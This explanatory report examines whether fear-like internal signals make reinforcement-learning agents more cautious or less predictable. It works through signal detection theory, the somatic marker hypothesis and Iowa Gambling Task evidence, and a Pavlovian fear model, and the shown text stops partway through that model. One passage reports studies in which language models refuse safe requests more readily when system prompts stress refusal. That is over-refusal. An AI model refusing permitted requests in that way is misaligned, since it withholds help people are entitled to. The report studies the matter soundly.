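# Do fear-like internal signals make artificial agents more cautious or less predictable?

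## What is an affect-like signal, and how would caution show?

An affect-like signal is a quantity inside an artificial agent that tracks how good or threatening the agent's situation is and broadly changes the agent's behaviour, whether or not the agent feels anything. Engineers usually call the signal fear or anxiety if it rises with signs of danger. The idea goes back to at least 1998, when Gadanho and Hallam described a learning robot whose fear rose with collisions. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) surveyed 52 papers on emotion in learning agents.

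Most of those researchers wanted agents that learned faster, and some wanted robots that people would find easier to read or like. For safety, the question is whether an agent that grows wary as danger approaches would avoid disasters, or would just avoid more things, including good ones, in ways that observers can't predict. Experiments can answer this only if "cautious" and "predictable" are defined precisely.

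### Learning from reward

Most agents in this literature learn by reinforcement, meaning trial and error guided by a numerical score. *Grounding Insight* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) simulates a cleaning robot simple enough to show every part of the method. The robot moves around a grid of 64 cells containing two patches of dirt, some vases and an exit. Its *state* is the cell it occupies and which patches it has cleaned, which makes 256 possible states. An *action* is a move, and each move earns a *reward* of +0.5 for cleaning a patch, −1 for breaking a vase, +1 for reaching the exit and 0 otherwise. The robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes and remembers.

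The robot's aim is to collect a high *return*, the total reward over time, with later reward usually counted less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), γ is 0.99, and a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. At γ = 0, the agent counts only the next reward.

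Since the return lies in the future, the agent has to estimate it. For each state s and action a it keeps a *learned value* Q(s,a), its current estimate of the return that follows from taking a in s. After every step it compares the estimate with what happened. The gap between them is the temporal-difference error,

δ = r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a),

where s′ is the new state and the maximum runs over the actions available there. The agent then moves the old estimate a fraction of the way towards the new one (a tenth, in the cleaning robot). When the robot breaks a vase, the value of the move that broke it drops. On later visits the loss can spread backwards to earlier moves that leave no better way out.

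So an ordinary agent learns to avoid harm without a fear signal. Anyone who adds one needs to explain what it contributes beyond the learned values.

### Function, feeling and display

Biologists faced the problem of definition first, because animals cannot report how they feel. Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, treats emotions as functional states and leaves open whether conscious experience accompanies them. He places them between reflexes, which are too narrow and rigid, and deliberate action, which is too slow. In a reflex such as a crayfish's escape response, a particular trigger produces a fixed, all-or-nothing movement. A fear state combines many different sights and sounds into one estimate of threat, which then alters breathing, heart rate, freezing and flight together.

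*Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* (Paul and Mendl, 2025) reviews a proposal that names four marks of affect-like states: valence (the state is good or bad), scalability (it comes in degrees), persistence (it outlasts its trigger) and generalisation (it has many triggers and many effects). The paper also explains that researchers add "-like" to "fear" to stay agnostic about feeling, and this report uses "affect-like" for the same reason. A robot that stops whenever something presses its bumper has a reflex. It would have an affect-like signal if an internal number rose with each bump and near miss, stayed high for a while, and meanwhile made the robot slow down, keep farther from obstacles and end exploration early.

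The definition requires the signal to affect behaviour. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies the same requirement to emotion, so a pattern with no causal effect would not count. The natural test is to change the signal while holding the outside situation fixed and see whether behaviour changes. Some psychologists want a stricter condition. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, use stricter criteria to dispute that language models have functional emotions.

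Displaying a signal is also separate from acting on it. Hilpert and colleagues' robot has a signal named Insight, the average size of the temporal-difference error over five steps, which they designed to show human teachers that the robot is learning. They describe it as an affect signal, but it has no influence on what the robot does. It also ignores the sign of the error, so outcomes that are better or worse than expected by the same amount raise it equally. Under the definition used here, it is only a readout. A fear variable could also govern every move without any outward sign, which would be more worrying for an overseer.

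### Where the signal acts

The signal can be added to the reward. The agent then learns from r = r̃ + r^Δ, where r̃ comes from the environment and r^Δ from the signal, so a situation that triggers fear counts as a small loss even when no damage occurs. This changes behaviour gradually, as the agent updates its learned values, and the change can persist after the signal fades. The agent also has a reason to avoid whatever raises the signal, which may not be the danger itself.

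Some designs adjust the settings of learning instead. Moerland and colleagues report that Von Haugwitz and colleagues set the discount factor to one minus fear. A harm 20 steps away then has a weight of 0.82 when fear is 0.01 and 0.12 when fear is 0.1. The agent gives less weight to distant harm as fear rises, so labelling a signal "fear" does not guarantee that it makes an agent more cautious.

The signal can also change how the agent picks actions without changing the values it has learned. A common rule chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is the action's learned value and T is a "temperature". If two moves have values 1.0 and 0.5, the agent picks the better one 99 per cent of the time at T = 0.1, but only 62 per cent of the time at T = 1. A signal that lowers T makes the agent choose its highest-valued action more often, and one that raises T makes it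 more random. Other designers use the signal to switch between whole sets of values, so that high frustration, for instance, switches the agent to a different behaviour.

Finally, the signal can be a lasting state that the agent carries from one decision to the next. Action values then take the form Q(s,a,e), where e is the emotional state. In the social robot Maggie, fear becomes part of the robot's state when it arises, and the robot learns separate action values for that state. One episode of fear can therefore alter many later decisions, including some far from whatever caused it.

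A designer does not have to decide in advance which variable will represent fear. In another system from the same survey, Williams and colleagues trained two internal nodes to tune a robot's navigation and named them only afterwards. They called one "fear" because it responded to pain and novelty, slowed the robot and made it weigh nearby costs more heavily.

### Caution and mere avoidance

An agent is more cautious if it has fewer catastrophes for a given loss of return, where a catastrophe is an outcome so bad that a good policy would almost never reach it. The number of catastrophes isn't enough by itself, because the cleaning robot could avoid breaking vases by never moving, and so never clean anything. An experiment therefore has to report both catastrophes and return. Many of the experiments in Moerland and colleagues' survey report a higher average reward, and others report fewer collisions,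 but neither figure alone shows that an agent has become more cautious.

Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to study perception, explains how two agents can avoid the same dangers at very different prices. Suppose that an agent meets 1,000 cases, of which 100 are dangerous. In each case it has some amount of evidence of danger, on average more in the dangerous cases than in the safe ones, but with overlap. It halts when the evidence passes a threshold. *Sensitivity* is how well the agent tells dangerous cases from safe ones. *Criterion* is how much evidence it needs before it holds back. If H is the share of dangerous cases in which it halts and F the share of safe ones, the standard estimates, which Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply to language models, are

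d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so d′ measures how many standard deviations separate the two kinds of case. An agent with a lower c halts more readily.

Suppose an agent halts in 70 of 100 dangerous cases and in 90 of 900 safe ones. Its designer wants it to halt in 85 of the dangerous ones.

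| Agent | Dangers caught | False halts | d′ | c | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As built | 70 | 90 | 1.81 | 0.38 | 880 |
| Lower criterion only | 85 | about 199 | 1.81 | −0.13 | about 786 |
| Better sensitivity | 85 | 90 | 2.32 | 0.12 | 895 |

Lowering the criterion buys 15 more catches with about 109 more false halts. Better sensitivity buys the same 15 for nothing. (The criterion falls somewhat in the last row too, because c is measured from the midpoint between the two kinds of case, and the midpoint shifts when dangerous cases stand out more. The threshold has not moved relative to the safe cases.)

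The lower criterion can still be the better choice. It adds about seven false halts for each extra danger it catches, so it is worthwhile whenever a missed danger does more harm than seven needless stops. Nesse and colleagues call this the "smoke detector principle", and *The “Clinician’s illusion” and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders* repeats their example of an impala that hears a noise behind a bush, too loud for a mouse but not loud enough to be certainly a lion. Running uses some calories and interrupts a meal, but if the impala stays, it may be killed. However, a designer can lower a threshold without building any fear into the agent, so a drop in accidents that comes with many more false halts is weak evidence for the fear signal in particular.

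Suppose that dangers cluster, with 90 in one half of the 1,000 cases and 10 in the other, and that a lasting fear state indicates which half the agent is in. With d′ still at 1.81, the agent could halt more readily in the dangerous half, catching 78 per cent of the dangers there, and less readily in the safer half, catching 40 per cent. In total it would catch about 74 dangers with about 71 false halts, improving on the original agent in both respects. It would be no better at judging any single case, but its criterion would shift at the right times, which is perhaps the most useful effect a persistent fear could have.

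Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether an agent has become more cautious or better at telling dangerous cases from safe ones. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of how a vision-language model assesses hazards, points out that when dangerous cases are common, a lower criterion for calling a case dangerous can raise accuracy while discrimination stays the same or gets worse. If 900 of the 1,000 cases in the example were dangerous, the same drop in criterion would raise the number of correct decisions from 720 to about 843.

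Response bias and sensitivity can vary separately in real systems. On a test of when a language model should call a software tool, Dong and colleagues found two models with almost equal balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64) but opposite faults. One rarely called the tool, even when it should have, and the other called it on most examples. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, varied the standing instructions given to 13 models that had to refuse unsafe requests and answer safe ones. All 13 refused more readily under instructions that stressed refusal than under instructions that stressed answering. The effects on sensitivity were smaller, and their direction varied between models.

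Fear may affect sensitivity as well as the criterion, though the evidence in people is mixed. *Acute threat enhances perceptual sensitivity without affecting the decision criterion* reports that the threat of an electric shock raised d′ slightly, from 1.55 to 1.66, with no detectable change in criterion. *The effect of anxiety and its interplay with social cues* reports that a similar threat clearly made participants more anxious but changed neither d′ nor the criterion. The effect of a given signal on sensitivity and criterion therefore needs to be measured in each case.

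### Predictable to whom?

An agent is predictable to the extent that an observer with specified information can forecast its actions. Many imprecise claims that agents are "erratic" come from not specifying what the observer knows.

Sometimes the agent really is random. The cleaning robot at first makes a random move one time in ten to explore. If it has four moves to choose from, an observer who knows its entire table of values can forecast at most 92.5 per cent of its moves at that setting. Variation between training runs is different. Two copies of the same program, trained from different random starting points, may settle on different routes round a vase and then follow them every time. An observer would be wrong about them only when using one copy's behaviour to forecast the other's.

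An agent can be hard to predict because its behaviour depends on a hidden state, an internal variable that the observer cannot see. This case matters most for fear. For example, a robot at a doorway might go through 95 per cent of the time when its fear is low and turn back 95 per cent of the time when its fear is high. If the two conditions are equally common, an observer who sees only the doorway can predict the robot's choice no better than by tossing a coin. An observer who can also read the fear level will be right 95 per cent of the time. If the robot instead chose at random with equal odds, reading its internal state would not improve the prediction.

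Information theory puts the difference in one line. Write A for the action, O for what the observer sees and Z for the hidden state:

H(A|O) = H(A|O,Z) + I(A;Z|O).

The left side is the observer's uncertainty about the action, in bits. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain if the observer could see the hidden state, and the second is the uncertainty that seeing it would remove. At the doorway the total is 1 bit, of which about 0.29 comes from randomness in the action and 0.71 from the observer not seeing the agent's fear state.

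An agent whose fear fades slowly after a scare may treat the same doorway differently from one minute to the next. In Murphy's notation, the agent's next internal state depends on its present state, its action and its new observation. If that update involves no chance, an observer who has the rule, the starting state and a complete record of actions and observations can calculate the fear level even if it is hidden, but few observers have all of that information. In *Artificial Emotion*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that emotion variables make a system more transparent only when someone can observe them, for example in a log written at the moment of decision.

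Untrained observers see even less of the full record. Hilpert and colleagues reviewed 816 statements people had made about learning agents and found that they often mistook exploration for aimlessness or a failure to learn. One person wrote, "The robot seems to be making its decisions randomly". Such a remark is good evidence of what the observer could predict, but not of how random the robot's decisions were.

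## Does emotion help people decide well?

Part of the case for giving a machine something like fear is that people seem to need it. In the 1990s, the neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed the best-known version of this claim, the somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that reasoning about a choice tends to go wrong unless emotional signals from the body guide it. Linquist and Bartol, in *Two Myths About Somatic Markers*, list AI among the many fields where researchers know the hypothesis. If Damasio is right, an agent that has only learned values may lack something that good decisions depend on. However, the evidence for the hypothesis is much weaker than its fame suggests.

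### The patients and the hypothesis

Damasio started from people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets. The most famous is Phineas Gage, a railway foreman whose 1848 blasting accident drove an iron bar up through his eye socket and out of the top of his skull. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006), in *The somatic marker hypothesis*, retell Damasio's account, in which Gage's intellect seemed intact but he could no longer hold down a job, took financial risks and fell out with his family. They add that other scholars dispute this account, and nobody could give Gage a modern test.

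A patient known as Elliot, or EVR in the early papers, is better documented. He was an accountant with a family. When he was 35, surgeons removed this region of his brain along with a tumour. He then lost his job because he was late and disorganised, he lost his savings in a bad business partnership, and his marriage ended. Yet he scored normally or better on tests of intelligence, memory and social understanding. He could spend hours trying to choose a restaurant, comparing menus and seating plans and driving to each one to see how busy it was, and still not decide. Damasio was most struck by how little emotion Elliot seemed to feel.

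According to Damasio, when a choice turns out well or badly, the body reacts with changes in the heart, gut, skin and muscles, and the brain links that reaction to the chosen option. When the person later considers a similar option, the reaction returns as a signal that he calls a *somatic marker*. A negative marker works as an alarm and a positive one as an incentive. The person discards the negatively marked options early and reasons carefully only about the rest. In his account, the ventromedial cortex makes the link, so a patient with damage there still knows the facts but gets no alarm. The patient has to work out the costs and benefits of every option, and either never reaches a decision or makes a bad one.

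Damasio added two claims that matter for testing the idea. One is that the brain can simulate the bodily reaction it would expect without involving the body, which he called the "as-if" loop. The other is that markers can work without the person noticing them. *Emotion, decision making and the orbitofrontal cortex* (2000), a review from his group, states this explicitly.

A somatic marker looks much like a learned value Q(s,a), which needs no bodily reaction. Damasio's hypothesis therefore needs evidence that the bodily signal, or the brain's simulation of it, contributes to decisions. It isn't enough to show that people learn from losses, or that brain damage stops them learning.

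### The Iowa Gambling Task

Elliot did well on laboratory tests but badly in everyday life, so Damasio's colleague Antoine Bechara and others at the University of Iowa designed a test that was more like it. The player gets a $2,000 loan in play money and four decks of cards, and takes one card at a time from any deck. The game ends after 100 cards, though the player doesn't know that. Every card from decks A and B wins $100, and every card from C and D wins $50. Some cards also carry a loss. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* (Chiu and Lin, 2007) gives the full schedule of wins and losses, and the figures below are calculated from the first ten cards of each deck.

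| Deck | Win per card | Losses in ten cards | Net over ten cards | Standard deviation of one card's net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, of $150 to $350 | −$250 | about $135 |
| B | $100 | one, of $1,250 | −$250 | $375 |
| C | $50 | five, of $50 | +$250 | $25 |
| D | $50 | one, of $250 | +$250 | $75 |

In the long run a player should take cards only from C and D. Two other features of the design caused problems later. The bad decks are also more volatile, so a signal that tracks volatility would look like one that tracks badness. The bad decks also look good at first. Deck B pays $100 eight times before its ninth card costs the player $1,250.

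Dunn and colleagues describe the experiments that made the task famous. In 1994 the Iowa group compared six patients with 44 healthy people. The healthy players gradually came to prefer C and D, while the patients kept preferring A and B. Elliot played several times and never improved.

In 1996 the group added skin conductance as a measure of emotion. This is how easily the skin carries a small electric current, and it rises with sweating and so with arousal. Both patients and healthy players reacted after they won or lost. After some play, the healthy players also began to react *before* taking a card, and more strongly when they were about to choose a bad deck. The patients never developed this anticipatory response, which Bechara and his co-workers interpreted as the somatic marker, or at least a sign of it on the skin.

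The most surprising claim from the 1997 experiment was that healthy players showed anticipatory responses, and a preference for the good decks, before they had even a hunch about which decks were good. The experimenters stopped ten healthy players and six patients after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask what they knew about the game and how they felt about it. According to *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, a 2005 paper by Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, the healthy players on average began to have a hunch at about the 50th card and could explain the game from about the 80th. About 30 per cent of them never became able to explain it but still played normally, while half of the patients could explain it and still played badly.

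On this reading, people can play the game well without understanding it or play badly despite understanding it, and a bodily signal would explain both results. The idea was appealing enough that hundreds of studies have used the task. A later section covers a version that researchers ran on language models.

### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the original questions missed some of what participants knew, because people who are asked to say everything they know tend to leave out whatever they aren't sure of. They also pointed out that the original evidence that people chose well before having any hunch had not reached statistical significance.

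They assigned 40 students at random to two groups. One group played with the original questions. The other answered a detailed questionnaire at the same points in the game. These players rated each deck and named the one they would choose if they could have only one from then on. They also estimated each deck's average result, its usual win, how many cards in ten carried a loss and how large the average loss was. The last three answers give a second, calculated estimate:

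net per card = win − (losses in ten cards ÷ 10) × average loss.

For deck B, correct answers give 100 − (1 ÷ 10) × 1,250 = −25 dollars. Maia and McClelland counted players as knowing what to do if their ratings favoured one of the better decks, and as also having a reason for doing it if their estimates favoured one too.

The Iowa group had scored every card drawn from deck A or B as a mistake. Maia and McClelland instead scored each choice against the cards the player had already seen, so a player who favors deck B for its first eight cards is choosing sensibly.

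Each time the game stopped, starting at card 20, most players could identify one of the better decks on every measure. They were better at saying which decks were good than at choosing them. Almost all the players who were choosing well could also say which deck they preferred, and the great majority gave payoff estimates that justified the preference. One of the few exceptions seemed to be playing at random. Another got the numbers wrong but described the decks in words well enough to guide her choices. The group that was asked the original questions reproduced the statistically significant results of 1997, so the disagreement probably came from the questions rather than the players.

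These results remove most of the reason to believe that people choose well before they know why, but they don't show that players used what they knew to choose. Maia and McClelland acknowledge that players may have worked out their answers only when asked, and that the same memories could have guided their choices in another way. They also asked no questions before card 20 and didn't measure skin conductance. It is still unclear what a player knows at card 12, around the time that the Iowa group saw the first anticipatory responses.

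In their 2005 reply, Bechara and colleagues accepted the new results but denied that they mattered. Their central claim was that emotional signals help people reason, whether or not those signals are conscious, and they considered how much players know about the decks a separate question. In their view, emotion helps people act on what they know. People often know the better course and fail to take it, and the patients who could explain the game but still lost were the extreme case.

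Dunn and colleagues call this a retreat, with some justification. Members of the Iowa group had written in 1999 that unconscious biases guide behaviour before conscious knowledge does. Without that claim, the hypothesis loses its most surprising prediction, and the argument depends much more on the patients. Bechara and colleagues reasonably ask why patients who know which decks are bad don't sweat, if the anticipatory response is only a result of that knowledge. Maia and McClelland had already suggested that the damage might cut the connections from knowledge to both action and the sweat glands. Both accounts predict that patients can know which decks are bad, not sweat and still choose badly, so such patients can't show which account is right.

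### Failing to unlearn

The Iowa group described its patients as having "myopia for the future", meaning that they take the $100 now and ignore the later loss. In a later version of the task, the good decks brought large immediate losses and even larger delayed gains. The patients also did badly on this version, which suggested that they were not simply greedy for rewards or indifferent to losses.

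Maia and McClelland object that short-sightedness can't explain failure at this game. Any loss on a card comes as soon as the card is drawn, so an agent that counted only the next reward would still learn to avoid deck B, where the average card loses $25.

They suggest that the patients have trouble *unlearning*. Decks A and B look best at first, so a player has to abandon a preference that early experience supported. In an earlier experiment by Rolls and colleagues, patients with damage in the lower frontal lobes learned to touch one pattern on a screen and leave another alone. When the experimenters reversed the rule, the patients could say that it had changed but did not adjust their behaviour. Fellows and Farah then reordered the cards within each deck of the gambling task so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start, without changing the decks' totals. In this version, patients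 with ventromedial damage performed about as well as healthy people.

This is probably the most damaging experiment for the hypothesis. A player of the reshuffled game still has to learn from losses which decks to avoid, which markers are supposed to make possible. Bechara and colleagues reply that abandoning a rewarded choice requires a "stop" signal, and that this signal is itself a somatic marker. They add that many of their patients do well on a card-sorting test that also requires changing rules, and that patients leave a bad deck after a loss but return to it sooner and more often than healthy players. The stop signal could explain why the patients fail at reversals, but not why people without markers would learn the reshuffled game normally.

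If Elliot's problem was that he unlearned too slowly, the matching fault in an artificial agent would be learned values that change too slowly when the world changes. A designer could try making the agent update faster before adding any fear-like signal.

### Deck B and rare disasters

The Iowa group's account also depends on healthy players being good at the game, but Dunn and colleagues report that about 20 per cent of healthy adults choose more from the bad decks than from the good ones. Some of these adults show normal anticipatory responses. The Iowa group described them as risk-takers who override their markers, an explanation it added after seeing the results.

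Chiu and Lin go further and argue that healthy players respond more to how often a deck loses than to its long-run total. In the original game, deck C's first five losses are $50 each, which cancels the $50 win, so the player breaks even on those cards. Chiu and Lin roughly doubled the stakes so that these cards became visible losses, but kept each deck's total over ten cards the same. Their 48 students played the game twice and both times preferred B and D, which lose on one card in ten, to A and C, which lose on five. The long-run totals made no significant difference. A review of the task by Latibeaudiere, Butler and Owens (2025), in *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, cites an earlier count in which participants chose bad deck B as often as good deck D in 13 of 17 studies.

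In the Iowa Gambling Task, healthy people with working emotions are drawn to deck B, a bad deck whose rare losses are large enough to wipe out everything it has paid. This may be the most important result in the literature for anyone interested in fear as a safety device, because deck B's loss is the nearest thing in the game to a catastrophe. Wright and Rakow (2023), in *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities*, describe a wider pattern: people who learn the odds by experience tend to give rare outcomes too little weight. An artificial fear signal that grew with each recent loss and then faded could have the same weakness. It would make the agent cautious about deck A, where losses are frequent, but not about deck B for most of the game.

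### Skin conductance and good choices

Players' bodies may react before a bad choice whatever the players know, and those who react more may play better. To test this, Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019) gathered 20 studies of 1,364 healthy people in *Sweating the small stuff*. Across the 15 studies that allowed a comparison of anticipatory responses with performance, covering 1,147 people, the combined correlation was .22 (95 per cent confidence interval .17 to .27). Squaring this correlation shows that about 5 per cent of the variation in performance is associated with variation in the responses.

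In their second analysis, Simonovic and colleagues tested whether the responses are larger before bad decks than before good ones. This is the more important test, because a signal that is about the same for every deck can't help the player avoid the bad ones. Across eight studies with 678 people, the effect was .10, or about 1 per cent of the variation, and they think unpublished null results would probably shrink it further. Two studies with only 12 people each found very large effects, of .73 and .77. The other six ranged from −.06 to .22.

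Both averages depend heavily on one Italian study of 445 people, which carries 40 per cent of the weight in the first analysis and 68 per cent in the second. Simonovic and colleagues rate the quality of the research as good overall, and find that a study's quality score did not predict the size of its effect. But none of the 20 studies reported calculating how many people it needed. Ten either modified the task or described it too briefly for others to repeat it, and only four reported following a standard procedure for measuring skin conductance. By the usual formula, a study needs about 160 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of .22. Of the 15 studies in the first analysis, only the Italian one was that large.

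Nearly all of this evidence comes from one card game. Wright and Rakow used a different task, in which the worse option changes partway through. Players chose repeatedly between two "money machines" that paid +10 or −10 points. One machine paid +10 half the time throughout. The other paid +10 on 70 per cent of rounds for the first 40 rounds and then, without warning, on only 30 per cent. A second experiment lasted 200 rounds and restored the 70 per cent rate after round 120. If a bodily alarm helps people notice that a good option has turned bad, the effect ought to appear in this task.

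The 36 players in each experiment learned. In the second experiment, they chose the better machine 14.6 times out of 20 just before the first change. After each change they adapted more slowly, reaching about 12.5 out of 20 by the end of each later phase. Skin conductance before the choice predicted a worse choice only in the first 40 rounds of the first experiment, and the effect disappeared once Wright and Rakow allowed for practice. After the result, losses produced a larger response than wins in the first experiment, but wins produced the larger response in the second, although the two experiments were almost identical in design.

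With only 36 people in each, these experiments could easily have missed a small effect. The game may also have made markers unnecessary. Players saw the results from both machines on every round, so they could do well by switching whenever the other machine had done better. Losing 10 points is also much milder than losing $1,250 from deck B. The results count against a strong, general role for bodily signals, but they don't rule out a weak or occasional one.

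The same two researchers had earlier used a game in which players pump up a balloon on a screen. Each pump earns points, which players lose if the balloon bursts before they bank them. Jarrett (2017), in *An influential theory about emotion and decision-making just failed a new test*, reports that across three studies players sweated more after a burst, but that their sweating did not predict whether they would pump again or stop. Like the cleaning robot's Insight signal, the sweating seems to have been only a readout.

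### Cause or by-product?

If the correlation of .22 is real, the responses might guide people's choices, or they might follow from knowing which decks are risky. Simonovic and colleagues acknowledge that the response may be "a correlate of good performance rather than a cause of it."

To test what the sweating response tracks, Tomb and colleagues rearranged the payoffs so that the *good* decks had the larger wins and losses. Players still chose the good decks more often, but they now sweated more before choosing them. The response seemed to follow the size of the stakes, which in the original game were larger for the bad decks. Damasio's group answered that markers can be positive, so the players might have been feeling attraction. Maia and McClelland point out that if the same rise in sweating can mean either "take it" or "leave it", the player needs some further signal to know which, and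 Damasio's group had not produced evidence of one.

The timing of the skin response is also a problem. Dunn and colleagues describe a simplified version of the task for monkeys, in which the response came after the animal had decided, while it was waiting for its reward, so it can't have influenced the decision. In people it is hard to tell whether the response came before or after the decision, because skin conductance changes over seconds. Latibeaudiere and colleagues recommend recording electrical activity from the scalp instead, which is fast enough to distinguish when a player weighs up a deck, responds and sees the result.

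Dunn and colleagues' review also describes an experiment in which Hinson and colleagues had players remember a string of digits during a harder version of the game. They played worse, and their anticipatory sweating developed less fully. They may have played worse because they lacked this signal. It is also possible that remembering the digits made it harder to work out which decks were good, and that both good choices and anticipatory sweating depend on working this out.

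The obvious experiment is to change the bodily signal and see whether people's choices change. The closest attempt tested epilepsy patients whose implants stimulate the vagus nerve, a main route from the body to the brain. They played once with the stimulator secretly on and once with it off. They started badly and improved with stimulation, but started well and got worse without it. Overall scores did not differ. This hints that bodily signals can affect choices, but it is weak evidence that they improve them.

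### Deciding without the body

People who have lost signals from the body should decide badly if good decisions require those signals. Dunn and colleagues review several such groups. Six patients with pure autonomic failure, a disease that stops the nerves from producing bodily responses such as sweating, played the gambling task better than healthy people. Patients with spinal injuries high in the neck, which block much of the feeling from the body, played normally. In contrast, 20 people with damage to their peripheral nerves did slightly worse than healthy players, but the Iowa group had published that study only as conference abstracts.

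Healthy players can also learn the game without the response. Crone and colleagues divided 96 students into good, moderate and poor players of a similar game. Only the good players reacted more before bad decks, yet the moderate group had also learned the game. Fernie and Tunney measured skin conductance and asked players what they knew, two methods that earlier researchers had mostly used separately. Wright and Rakow report that Fernie and Tunney's players did well and began to show partial knowledge around the 20th card. Their skin conductance never differed between good and bad decks.

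Defenders of the hypothesis have an answer to each of these cases. Patients with autonomic failure still have feeling in their muscles, and patients with spinal injuries still get signals from hormones and from the face. Anyone who gets no signals from the body might rely on the as-if loop, in which the brain simulates the body's reaction. Each reply is reasonable alone, but Dunn and colleagues complain that if all of them are accepted, almost no patient's good decisions could count against the hypothesis.

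The as-if loop also makes the theory less distinctive. If a simulated reaction works as well as a real one, people need only a quick, learned evaluation of each option, stored in the brain. Hardly anyone would dispute that, and an ordinary reinforcement learner already stores such an evaluation as Q(s,a).

People tend to conflate three claims about bodily signals and good choices. The evidence supports the most modest one, that the signals accompany good choices, though the link is small and may reflect the stakes more than the danger. Whether the signals cause good choices is unproven. The claim that good choices require signals from the body itself is probably false, at least for this kind of task. Bechara and colleagues mention that in some tasks their patients, who lack normal emotional reactions, make better decisions than healthy people. Even the group that proposed the hypothesis considers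 it an open question when emotion helps and when it interferes.

### The edges of a decision

Linquist and Bartol think researchers have been looking for markers in the wrong part of the decision. They divide deciding into five stages: noticing that a decision is needed, thinking of options, deliberating about them, evaluating them, and acting on the result. Damasio and his colleagues have placed markers at every stage at different times. Their accounts also vary on whether markers are necessary or merely helpful, and on whether they improve speed, accuracy or both. Linquist and Bartol count 38 different hypotheses that could go by the same name, and a finding that supports one may have no bearing on the rest.

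Linquist and Bartol then return to tests that Elliot took before the gambling task existed. He produced more solutions to awkward social situations than healthy people did. When the situation involved a temptation, such as a bank teller handing over too much money, he also thought of more consequences. His step-by-step plans for goals such as making friends in a new neighbourhood contained more relevant steps than usual, and he reasoned about moral dilemmas at a normal adult level. The middle stages of his decision-making therefore seem to have been intact. Linquist and Bartol conclude that markers, if they matter at all, matter at the start or end of a decision, when a person notices that it is time to decide or becomes motivated to act. Damasio had considered both possibilities in 1985 and later dropped them.

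The researchers acknowledge that this interpretation rests on how one man, Elliot, handled hypothetical problems. It is weakest on evaluation, because Elliot had nothing at stake when he judged a dilemma in a story. Reports also conflict on whether he answered such questions without hesitation or had to be prompted. The gambling task can't settle the issue either, because the experimenter tells the player when to choose and the player can't decline to act.

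Still, the proposal suggests a more limited job for an artificial fear signal. It could interrupt the agent when something looks dangerous, so that it reconsiders, without changing its values. (Pavlovian fear, which triggers withdrawal without any weighing of options, is separate evidence for a signal of roughly this kind.) Linquist and Bartol compare the failure of such a mechanism in Elliot's damaged cortex to a loose wire, which sometimes passes no current when it should and sometimes sparks for no reason. He rushes into a ruinous business deal when the signal fails to fire, and spends the afternoon driving between restaurants when it fires too easily. If they are right, a single faulty signal could make an agent reckless in one situation and paralysed in the next, and an observer who couldn't see the signal would have trouble predicting which.

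## Does a separate fear system make learning safer?

Pavlovian fear is much better established than somatic markers. A rat that has learned that a tone comes before a shock will press a lever for food less often while the tone sounds, even if pressing has no effect on the shock. Predicting harm is enough to make the rat hold back. Psychologists contrast this with *instrumental* learning, in which an animal learns what each action leads to. The cleaning robot is a purely instrumental learner. In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2024) added a Pavlovian fear system to an instrumental learner to test whether the learner would suffer less harm.

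### Why keep a separate record of harm?

An ordinary learner adds reward and punishment into a single return, so a later gain can cancel an early injury. Suppose one route does 0.5 of damage on the way to a reward of 1, and another does no damage but earns only 0.1. Without discounting, the returns are 0.5 and 0.1, so the agent learns to take the damaging route. That is the right choice if damage and reward are interchangeable. But if damage builds up until the agent breaks, it never collects the later rewards that were supposed to make up for the damage. A single return could in principle include that loss, but the agent might have to break to learn about it.

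Mahajan and colleagues call the conflict between learning quickly and staying unharmed the *safety-efficiency dilemma*. It is a special case of the choice between exploring new options and exploiting known ones. Many engineers have agents explore early and exploit later, which assumes that the agent can recover from early losses. Mahajan and colleagues instead propose a second memory that records only punishments, so that later rewards cannot erase them.

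### How the model works

The instrumental system is the ordinary learner from the first section, with learned values Q(s,a) and a reward R that may be positive or negative. The fear system uses only the punishment in R,

p = −min(R, 0),

and learns how much punishment to expect from each state onwards:

Vₚ(s) ← Vₚ(s) + α[p + γVₚ(s′) − Vₚ(s)].

The learning rate α is 0.1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Vₚ is learned for each place rather than each move, and treasure beyond a painful patch doesn't affect it. It falls only if the agent returns to that place and receives less pain than predicted.

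Certain moves count as withdrawal, and fear adds to the score of those moves alone:

ρ(s,a) = (1 − ω)Q(s,a) + ωVₚ(s) if a is a withdrawal move,

ρ(s,a) = (1 − ω)Q(s,a) otherwise.

The agent then picks moves by the temperature rule from the first section, with ρ in place of Q. The weight ω runs from 0, which gives an ordinary learner, to 1, at which only fear counts. Rearranging the formulas shows what ω does. Withdrawing scores higher than advancing when

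Vₚ(s) > [(1 − ω)/ω] × [Q(s, advance) − Q(s, withdraw)].

At ω = 0.1, the expected punishment has to be nine times the advantage of continuing. At 0.5, it only has to be larger than the advantage, and at 0.9, a ninth of the advantage is enough.

A designer can fix ω or let it follow recent surprise. In the flexible version, the agent keeps a running average Ω of the size of its temporal-difference errors δ and scales it:

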